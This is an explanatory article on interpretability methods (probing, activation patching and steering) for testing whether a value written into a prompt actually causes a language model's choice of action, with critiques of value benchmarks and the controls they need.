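# Internal evidence that an instructed value drives a language model's choice of action

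## What would it mean for an instructed value to drive a model's choice?

A large language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. People use these models for advice and, increasingly, to choose between courses of action. One easy way to influence the choice is to write a value into the prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, put "You value Stimulation" and a one-line definition into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses a longer instruction that begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". A value that the prompt tells the model to act on is an instructed value. The model's answer often fits the instructed value, but this does not show that the value produced the answer. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers the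 network computes between prompt and answer. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computation.

Suppose a user holds a permanent post in a public agency and has an offer from a start-up. The prompt describes the situation, tells the model to act on either security or stimulation, and offers two options, (A) stay in the post or (B) go to the start-up. The two versions of the prompt form a minimal pair because they differ only in the value named. If the model answers A under "security" and B under "stimulation", the instruction must have changed the answer, but this doesn't show how. The words "security" and "permanent post" often appear together in ordinary text, and a network could link them without using what security means. The model may also lean towards staying whichever value it is told to act on, in which case the instruction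 has little effect on its choice of A under "security". The example is a simplified version of a test in *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which has 15,000 four-option questions built on the same principle from real requests for advice.

Many of the studies take their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory divides human values into ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Security, which Schwartz defines as "safety, harmony, and stability of society, relationships, and self", belongs with conformity and tradition in a group called conservation. Stimulation ("excitement, novelty,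 and challenge in life") belongs to the opposed group, openness to change. Security and stimulation suit a two-option test because an act that serves one tends to defeat the other. Schwartz (2022) describes people's values as goals that motivate action and standards that guide the choice between actions. Whether anything inside a language model plays that role is an open question, and using Schwartz's terms does not answer it. Some work uses a different set of values. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has ten of its own, including curiosity, patriotism and rest.

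### From prompt to choice

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

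The usual picture of what the layers do comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running state, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. After layer *n* the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

state after layer *n* = token vector + what layer 1 added + … + what layer *n* added

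Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Information added to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a trace of the word "security" can persist through many layers whether or not any of them uses it.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches these techniques to beginners, explains that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, but never on later ones. In the job example, if the instruction comes first in the prompt, the activations at the word "security" are identical whatever options follow. They can carry information about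 security in general, but not about which job would be more secure for this user. Any link between the value and the two jobs has to form at later positions, after attention has carried information about the value forward.

At the last position the model converts its final state into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For two answers the conversion has a simple form:

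P(A) / P(B) = exp(logit of A − logit of B)

Most experiments measure the logit difference (the quantity in brackets) or the probabilities instead of the answer alone, because an instruction can shift the model's preference without changing its answer. Suppose the logit difference between "stay" and "go" is 3 under the security instruction and 1 under the stimulation instruction. The odds in favour of staying are then about 20 to 1 and 2.7 to 1, respectively. Because the model has a strong default preference for staying, it answers "stay" both times. A count of answers would record no effect, even though changing the instruction shifted the logit difference by 2.

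Writing out reasoning before answering complicates this, because the model produces one token per run and each token is added to the input of the next run. The instruction then affects the choice partly through the model's own text. An experimenter can avoid this by reading the logits immediately after the prompt, but that situation is less natural.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation with thousands of numbers is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, have a dot product of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Adding twice the direction changes the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the dot product to 4.6. If the direction represented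 security, the dot product would measure the amount of security in the activation, and adding the direction would increase it. Zhang and colleagues use directions in both ways.

The idea that a value has a direction at all is an empirical assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong one, in which they encode all or nearly all features that way. Work on instructed values needs only the weak version, and only for the values it studies. Even then, a direction can change from layer to layer, and directions for different features are seldom orthogonal, so pushing along one affects others. Some overlap is expected among Schwartz's values, since his theory places security and conformity next to each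 other. Han and colleagues find a value's direction by averaging the activations over responses that express the value and subtracting the average over responses that do not.

Three kinds of experiment use these ideas. A probe is a small predictor, often little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to identify a property from a model's activations. In the job example, it would take an activation and return "security" or "stimulation".

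Activation patching copies an activation from a run with one instruction into the same layer and position of a run with the other instruction. If the logit difference then shifts towards the first run's answer, this suggests that the choice depends on something in the copied activation.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, with no second prompt. Researchers then compare the model's choices, or their probabilities, at different steering strengths, as Zhang and colleagues did for ten values in six open models. Alternatively, they let the model write freely while steering it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) does this, computing one vector for each Schwartz value.

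Patching and steering are both interventions, but a patch inserts a state that the model computed for another prompt, while a steering vector can be any length the experimenter chooses. A long vector may push the model into states that no prompt would produce.

### Four claims in one sentence

To say that an instructed value drove a model's choice is to say that the instruction produced an internal representation of the value, and that this representation caused the choice. In a loose sense, this is true of every model, because a prompt can affect the logits only through activations. A more informative hypothesis has to specify a particular state, in a particular place, that represents the instructed value, such as security, and not something else.

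Lincroft and colleagues divide the methods into observational ones, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses. For beginners this is a fair start. It is too generous to interventions, though, and it runs together four claims that call for different evidence:

1. A probe can decode the instructed value from the activations.
2. Changing the representation changes the choice.
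3. The model's ordinary computation, with nobody interfering, uses the representation to arrive at the choice.
4. The model uses what the value means, and not a cue that happens to go along with it.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They attribute much of this to the field's loose use of verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" rather than to bad findings.

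A probe that decodes the instruction from a model's activations shows that the two are associated, but how much this matters depends on which activations it reads. A probe on an early layer at the word "security" itself is almost guaranteed to succeed, because it only has to recognise the token. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes this point about hints that an experimenter plants in a prompt. Success at the last position, where the model is about to answer, means that attention has carried the information (or something correlated with it) to a place where it could affect the choice, though it may not. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this outside the study of values. The activations of an agent in a small grid world revealed its situation quite well, but the edits the researchers tried on those activations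 gave them little control over its next move.

Testing whether a representation affects the choice requires changing it, by patching or steering, and checking whether the choice changes. The model computes its logits only from the final activation at the last position, so copying that whole activation from the security run into the stimulation run would transfer the answer even if the network had never represented a value. Changes at earlier sites and narrower changes provide stronger evidence. But almost any foreign activation will disturb the output somewhat, so Eftekharizadeh asks for a matched control, an intervention built by the same procedure with the identity of the variable removed, and counts only the effect in excess of the control's. A result that survives this comparison shows that the intervention is sufficient to move the choice under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues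 stress that this does not establish necessity; the model may have other routes to the same answer.

Ordinary use is harder to establish, and it is arguably what most people mean when they say a value drives a choice. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding made use a condition of representation in 2023. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports it, her "Use Criterion" requires that the system use the information in a pattern of activations to perform its task. Steering alone cannot show that this requirement is met. For example, a vector that directly raises the logit of "B" would make the model choose the start-up under the security instruction. On a chart, it would look like a stimulation vector, even though the model never used such a state in the unmodified run. Patching has a related weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey,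 notes that a patch can reproduce the expected output through components that are normally dormant. *Position* (2026), which audits the causal claims of interpretability papers, therefore lists the absence of such dormant circuits among patching's assumptions.

Better evidence that a model ordinarily uses a representation would show that the instruction produces it without the researcher's intervention and that later components use it during a normal run. Removing the representation should then weaken the instruction's effect on the choice. Researchers trace the path from instruction to choice by measuring many individual components and combining the results. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that combining them can mislead, because patching one site at a time cannot in general reveal whether a component's effect would stay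 the same if another component upstream changed.

The claim about meaning is separate from these, because a model might regularly use an internal state that represents something other than the instructed value. In the job example, the instruction "security" adds several things to the prompt at once: the word itself, words that often appear with it, perhaps a cautious tone, and a demand to comply. A direction that separates the two runs could track any of them. If they always vary together, even a careful intervention can't distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with sentiment and topic, which a method cannot distinguish when every example changes both.

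The choice of prompts can tell them apart. One can replace the word "security" with a paraphrase of its definition, or remove from the options every term they share with it, and see whether the same internal state appears and affects the choice in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for reading internal states when they trained probes on abstract descriptions of a value and then applied them to stories that never name the value. A stricter test reverses which option the value favours. If the agency announces that it will close within the year and the start-up offers a five-year guaranteed contract, security favours going. A model that merely associates the word with staying will still answer "stay", and a patch or steering vector that carries only that association will still push the model towards that answer.

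Failing a test for one of the four claims does not rule out the others. A model could use a value in a form that no simple probe can detect, or through components that nobody patched. Eftekharizadeh therefore interprets a failed test only as "not established", and only for the site, strength and measure of output that the experimenter tried.

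## Why is a high score at picking the matching action not enough?

The four-option questions come from VALACT-15K, a dataset that Huang and colleagues built from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, 600 each on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The prompt asked for only the action, not its benefits, in at most two sentences. Huang and colleagues then divided the twenty actions into five questions, with each option in a question representing a different value.

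In the main test of instructed values, one of the four values in each question was chosen at random as the target. The models had to pick the option that best reflected this value, given its name, definition and some examples of matching behaviour in the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 picked the intended option 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Two human experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions.

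A second version told the model to be a person who strongly holds the value and to answer as that person would. This is closer to acting on a value than to recognising one, and accuracy fell. Gemini lost the most, 3.9 points on average and 6.6 on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and interpret it as a gap between knowing which action fits a value and choosing it. They also report drops of up to 10% on questions a model had answered correctly in the first version. Part of that larger drop comes from how the questions were selected, since accuracy on questions the model had already answered correctly can only stay level or fall.

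Accuracy was almost the same across five wordings of the prompt, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.8% in the first version and 1.7% in the second. It also changed little when each of the other three values in a question was made the target (2.1%). Two other checks, on sampling randomness and language, apply to parts of the study where the prompt named no target. None of the four checks controls for words that the value's description shares with the right option. Every prompt in both versions contains the value's name, definition and examples, so a model that only matched words would have scored just as consistently.

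### Other routes to the right option

In the paper's sample question, a separated parent is upset that the child's father plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new partner. One option is to remind him of "the family traditions and values" they had agreed to uphold. A model instructed to act on tradition could pick this option by matching the word "tradition". GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote each option for a named value, so such overlap is easy to produce. Huang and colleagues do not report how common it is.

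Simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter. Imagine a program that has no information about what any value means. In 85% of the questions it finds a cue that leads to the right option, and in the rest it guesses among four:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.8875

This is 88.75%, almost exactly the reported average. The 85% figure is there to reproduce that score and is not an estimate of how many VALACT-15K questions contain a cue. The example shows that the score does not rule out that the four models work this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

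An option can also reveal its value without repeating a word. A model that writes ten actions at once may use a formula for each value, such as insisting for power and offering help for benevolence. Two of the four tested models had written the options and might recognise their own formulas. Huang and colleagues checked that models don't systematically prefer one writer's options to the other's, but a model without that preference could still use the formulas to identify the value. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which looks at multiple-choice tests in general, suggests that the growing use of model-written options makes such shortcuts more common.

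Some evidence suggests that models can do more than this. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 1,000 existing Russian texts that had not been written to illustrate a value. The models had to name the main value in each text, given only the names of Schwartz's ten values. They were right 68.3% of the time overall, and the best model reached 85.9%. About half of the errors (50.9%) fell on a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% expected from each model's general tendency to overuse certain labels. The gap between 68.3% and 88.7% means little, because choosing among ten labels is harder than choosing among four options, and two human annotators chose the same label for only 62.4% of the texts. The pattern of errors is more informative, because word matching alone would not obviously produce it. When Chetvergov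 and colleagues examined 62 texts that at least half the models had misread in the same way, the confusions involved matters such as who benefits from an action, not isolated words. However, this is evidence only about recognising values, and a model could recognise a value without acting on it.

A third possibility is that the model would have chosen the same action without the instruction. Models have strong defaults. When Huang and colleagues asked ten models for the most appropriate action, with no value in the prompt, the value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found similar preferences across 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose.

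Default preference cannot explain the 88.7%, however. Because the target was random, a model that always gave its favourite answer would be right about one time in four. A model that always answered A would also score about 25%. Both explanations matter more in small or lopsided tests. If the job example only ever used the security instruction, a model that leans towards staying would score 100%, and so would a model that prefers whichever option comes first. Position is easier to control for, by presenting the options in every order and averaging the scores. Huang and colleagues don't report doing this for the models. A later section covers how a model internally links a letter to an option.

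### Controls that use only the answers

The most basic control is to ask the same question with no value in the prompt. If a model says "stay" 90% of the time without an instruction and 95% of the time when told to act on security, the instruction has added only five percentage points.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. The models responded to dilemmas between opposed Schwartz values, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value. Without an instruction, power ranked ninth of ten for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max. When the prompt told the model to play a character whose "single supreme principle" was a given value, that value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. Two of these results are uninformative because the value already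 ranked first without the instruction (security for GPT-5.2 and universalism for Qwen3-Max). Default preference can't fully explain the other 18, but word matching still could, because the instruction included the value's definition and GPT-4o may give high scores to responses that echo it. GPT-4o's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, but people might also reward the echo.

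Other instructions have had much less effect. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, found that users could not effectively change models' value priorities through the system prompt on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put a model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt, and many models' choices then agreed with the ranking less than before. These findings don't contradict the 20 out of 20, because a list of 16 priorities is harder to follow than one supreme principle. But we can infer little about one instruction or model from a baseline for another.

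A baseline leaves the value's name in the instructed prompt, so another control describes the value without naming it. *Teaching Values to Machines* includes an extreme version, in which the prompt contains no description, only a values questionnaire already filled in by a model that had been told to hold the value. The score is the correlation, times 100, between how values relate to behaviour in the models and how they relate to behaviour in people. Averaged over seven models, it was 59.0 when the prompt named and described the value and 41.5 with the questionnaire alone. The models differed widely, however. Qwen3-235B fell from 56.4 to 16.8, while GPT-OSS-120B went from 65.6 to 67.6. For GPT-OSS-120B, at least, the explicit instruction was unnecessary. Qwen's fall is harder to interpret, because a model might fail to infer the value from 40 ratings but still use its meaning when told what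 it is. The questionnaire's wording may also overlap with that of the behaviours in the test.

Paraphrasing is a milder control, but its effect depends on the new wording. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small models to give low ratings to statements expressing one value, then measured whether their judgments of Reddit disputes moved in the expected direction. For conformity, the judgments moved 2.4 to 3.6 points in the wrong direction. After GPT-4o rewrote the statements to describe actions instead of restraint, training on them moved the judgments 2.0 to 3.6 points in the expected direction. Rewriting the universalism statements the opposite way, from actions to restraint, changed the result for Qwen3 8B from 14.6 points in the expected direction to 11.8 points in the wrong direction.

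These results come from training rather than from instructions in a prompt, but they show that two descriptions of nominally the same value can have very different effects. The rewrites may also have changed the meaning. One turned a statement about "establishing my own goals" into one about the importance of clear personal goals, which loses much of the idea of self-direction. Anyone who replaces a value's name with a paraphrase has to check that the paraphrase still describes that value.

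The options need to be reworded too. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of why models agree with their users, a new description of an answer must fit only that answer and reuse none of its content words, so "chloroplasts" becomes "the green organelle in plant cells". A value test would also have to avoid the words in the value's name and definition. The option about family traditions might then become "remind him how both your families have always handled this". If accuracy fell, the original score had probably depended on wording. If accuracy held, that would rule out exact word overlap but not looser association, because a network can link "have always" to tradition just as it links "permanent post" to security.

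An experimenter has to vary association and meaning independently to separate them. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, does this on a small scale. Six sets of scenarios combine a risky-sounding word, present or absent, with circumstances that do or don't make the action consequential. In all six, the circumstances had at least as large an effect as the word on how often ten models went ahead without asking. The word also had an average effect of its own in every set.

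The job example has a stable agency in one version and a closing one in the other. To give it the same form, we can put the agency post in a department called either Security or Records. Under the instruction to act on security, a model that uses the meaning ignores the department's name, while a model that only matches words stays whenever the name is Security. The two models give opposite answers only when the Security department is about to close, so a test needs that case to distinguish them. Even a model that answers that case correctly may be using a subtler cue, such as the word "guaranteed" in the start-up's offer.

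Reversing the instruction is another way to make a shortcut fail. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models a role on one side of a dilemma, a role on the other side, or no role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, scores for expressing the value came out in the expected order, with the no-role prompt in the middle. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points on a six-point scale, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power. A default preference would stay the same across prompts, so this order is evidence against it. Word matching could still produce the order, because the opposing role brings its own vocabulary, just as "security official" suggests safety and "civil-rights activist" suggests privacy.

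A harder reversal keeps the word but negates it, for instance by telling the model to choose as someone who doesn't care about security. A matcher that overlooks the negation will keep choosing the secure option and score below chance. But a matcher that finds the secure option and avoids it will pass, and will do so every time if there are only two options.

In the last control, test designers remove part of the question, often showing the model only the options. If the model still finds the right one, it must be getting it from the options. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a short passage continues, *Answer Matching* cites accuracies of up to 70% without the passage. On MMMU Pro, whose questions have ten options and refer to an image, it reports 51% with neither image nor question. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses this test as a filter, flagging questions by a majority vote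 of three models that see only the options.

VALACT-15K needs a different version of this test, one that removes the Reddit post but keeps the value and the options. If the value were removed too and the target were random, no model could beat 25% on average, because nothing in the options indicates which value the experimenter picked. High accuracy without the post would mean that models can find the right option without considering the parent's situation. It would not prove that they match words, since an appeal to family traditions expresses tradition in almost any situation. Similarly, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that when models reason before answering, some of their success with options alone comes from shallow cues, but some comes from inferring the missing question, which takes real ability.

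### Stated values and chosen actions

Other studies compare the values a model states with the actions it chooses, usually without instructing it to hold any value. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings (12 countries and 11 topics), then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

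Shen and colleagues also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here measures success on the rarer answer, disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, a much wider gap than between their shares of conflicting answers, which were 15.5% and 19.2%. Shen and colleagues put the F1 of random answers at about 0.3. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's conflicts, it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Since 70% to 80% of all answers were agreement, a model could be consistent most of the time just by agreeing with everything.

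Later work suggests that part of the gap comes from how researchers ask. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their values. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between stated and chosen priorities rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When the models could also give these answers in the concrete dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to rank.

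In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) replaced the choice between two actions with written advice and removed explicit mentions of values from the scenarios. On a similar scale, where random answers score about 0.3, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Reasoning step by step before giving the advice lowered the score for three of them (GPT-4o's fell from 0.453 to 0.415) and raised it slightly for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. A model's written reasoning can therefore mention a value that has no visible effect on its advice, so the reasoning can't replace evidence about how the model reached its answer.

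## Can an instructed value be read from the model's activations?

The most direct way to examine what happens between the prompt and the answer is to train a probe on the model's activations. For the job example, a researcher could write 500 situations, each with a secure option and a stimulating one, and run the model on every situation under both instructions. Each of the 1,000 runs yields an activation at the chosen layer and token position. The researcher labels each activation +1 if the instruction was "security" and −1 if it was "stimulation", then trains the probe to predict the label from the activation.

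The standard predictor is logistic regression. It computes w · x + b, where x is the activation, w contains one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. A positive result means "security". Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

sum over examples of log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where y is the label. An example with y = +1 and w · x + b = 3 adds about 0.05 to the first part, while a confident mistake, with w · x + b = −3, adds about 3.05. The second part, whose strength λ the researcher sets, keeps the weights small. This matters because an activation often has more numbers than the researcher has examples. A weighted sum with that many weights can separate almost any labels, even random ones, on the examples used to fit it, so only accuracy on new examples counts.

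Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, followed these steps for requests to AI assistants. Their labels recorded whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and chose the layer using separate validation data. They kept all variants of a scenario together in either the training set or the test set, and five of the 25 subject areas appeared only in the test set. In four models, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests.

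A value probe also needs to be trained and tested on separate situations, and the test prompts need to word the instruction differently so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "security". For example, it could be trained on prompts that name the value and tested on prompts with the instruction "choose whatever keeps your position safe and stable".

### Two results that are almost guaranteed

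In principle, a researcher can always recover the prompt's instruction from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models map different texts to different activations, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those activations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the instruction, but in practice it usually can.

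Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, trained probes to tell which of five categories a system prompt belonged to, such as persona, safety or output format. Across 14 models the average accuracy was 97.8%, against 21% for guessing, and it exceeded 85% at every layer. The probes also identified safety instructions, which changed the models' activations about as little as near-empty instructions did. The data came from only 19 system prompts, each combined with 100 queries. An ordinary random split puts every system prompt in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned to identify the individual prompts rather than safety or persona in general.

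Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations can't contain more information about any property than the text does, because the model computes them from the text alone. If two instructions are equally likely, the instructed value is one bit of information. The prompt already contains that bit, and no layer can add to it. A probe measures how easily a simple predictor can extract the information. This matters because attention and the multilayer perceptrons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so later components could in principle use the instructed value if a weighted sum can recover it.

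Predicting the model's choice can also be too easy. At the last position and last layer, the logit difference is close to a weighted sum of the activation's components, so a probe there will predict any model's answer, however the model arrived at it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own probes have this problem, since a model that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere.

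A more informative test is to predict the model's choice from the activation at the last position before the answer, at a layer well before the final one. If the activation predicts the choice better than the instruction and the text of the question do, the model has already combined the instruction with the situation in a way that simple features of the prompt don't capture.

### What a probe has to beat

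Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech. They gave every word a random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can only memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference of 26.0 points, which they call selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise more of the tags.

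Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains, and that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an activation that contains the answer. For an instructed value, though, we know the amount of information in advance, but not whether it is in a form the model could readily use. A simple probe with a control task is better for testing that.

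A probe's control has to rule out the shortcut that the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a task when patched into it. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 AUROC in the Qwen model and 0.28 in the Llama model. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful case above a random failed one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The equivalent control in a value experiment would shuffle the model's choices among runs with the same instruction. A probe that had picked up only the instruction would then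 do no better than its control.

Control tasks don't rule out shortcut matching, because a probe can find the word "security" in the activations without memorising anything. Ruling it out requires a text baseline, a predictor trained on the same examples but without access to the model's later layers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that a probe on the last prompt token identified which of three approaches suited a request for advice with 65.4% accuracy, while a probe on the input embeddings, the token vectors before any layer has processed them, reached 59.9%. The model's replies took the suitable approach only 30.8% of the time, but the small difference between the two probes makes this weaker evidence that the model works out the suitable approach and then fails to use it.

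Choo and colleagues compared their probes with text classifiers based on words, word fragments and sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a text). They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many USB-C cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that the assistant has to check live inventory, but the request includes the number. On these requests, the probes beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. Researchers could test a value probe in the same way by giving the department that is about to close the name "Security".

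Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested probes on a case closer to a choice between instructions. The system prompt contained an instruction to use one format or style, the user asked for another, and the probe predicted which the model would follow. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at the last prompt token, compared with about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. A baseline given only the type of conflict, the phrasing styles and which instruction came from the system prompt and which from the user reached 0.80, because the model nearly always resolves some conflicts the same way.

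The 17-point gap probably overstates what the activations add. Suppose the model always writes JSON, a structured data format, when either the system prompt or the user requests it. It then follows whichever one requested JSON. The baseline adds one weight for the type of conflict to another for the assignment of sides, so it can't represent this pattern across 41 conflicts with different defaults, while a probe with thousands of weights can. A fairer baseline would use the model's usual choice for each combination of conflict and sides.

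High accuracy also doesn't show that a probe has found a unique direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted probes in three standard ways, with peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. The average absolute cosine similarity between the probes' directions ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means parallel. The direction that best separated the outcomes hardly changed the model's behaviour when they added it to the activations.

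When a model reasons before it answers, it matters even more where the activations are read. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied whether an assistant following a group conversation speaks up or stays silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a text baseline. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. For a version of the model trained to decide immediately, a probe at the prompt reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the text baseline. The reasoning model had apparently not yet decided when it finished reading the conversation. However, a probe applied after the reasoning doesn't establish how the model decided, because by then the activations also contain the model's written explanation, and a value found in them may have come from that text.

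### From descriptions of a value to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes for patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, and a language model then explained every sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o scored each word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. The probes learned to predict these scores, token by token, from the output of the multilayer perceptron at one layer:

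P(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

loss = average of (y − P(x))² + 0.0001 × (sum of the weights' absolute sizes)

Here y is GPT-4o's score. If the probe predicts 4 for a word with a score of 6, the squared error is 4. The second term pushes the weights towards zero, so the probe relies on few of the activation's numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the layer where the predictions correlated best with the scores on held-out explanations. This layer was around the middle of most networks (layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B) but early in Gemma2-9B (layer 8 of 42).

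They then tested whether a probe trained on abstract explanations could detect the same value in other kinds of text. One test used 80 to 170 stories and events per value from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. The other used the models' own written reasoning about situations that involved a decision. In both tests, as with the held-out explanations, each value's probe scored texts about that value higher on average than texts about the other nine, for all six models. On the stories, the scores also agreed well with relevance ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5.

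The probes may still depend heavily on the value's name. The prompt for the original sentences required GPT-4o to use the name in each one. In one published explanation, "patriotism" receives the maximum score of 6, while "nation" gets 4 and "loyalty" 3, so a probe that responds to the name gets much of its task right. A probe that detected only the name would fail on a story in which children spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, since the word "curiosity" never appears. But some of the stories contain the name. In one, a scientist persists out of ego and "not by courage", and in another, a failing power grid is "not a system at rest".

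The comparison is also between probes, not between probes and text. A classifier that had learned to associate the words "hidden" and "deciphering" with curiosity would show the same pattern. In the test on written reasoning, the model was instructed to analyse the situation "only from the perspective of human-value", so the probes were applied to activations from text about values. The prompt also didn't give the model a value to act on, and the probes didn't have to predict its choice.

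Zhang and colleagues also steered along w while the model read a situation with two options, and measured the probability of the option that expressed the value. Positive steering strengths raised this probability and negative ones lowered it. In one example, a student's friend from a rival country wants to discuss politics over dinner. Without steering, Llama3-8B chose to engage with the topic. With strong steering towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the positive aspects of the student's own country. Steering also changed judgments about whether a story related to a value, but had no clear effect on judgments about whether an abstract explanation did.

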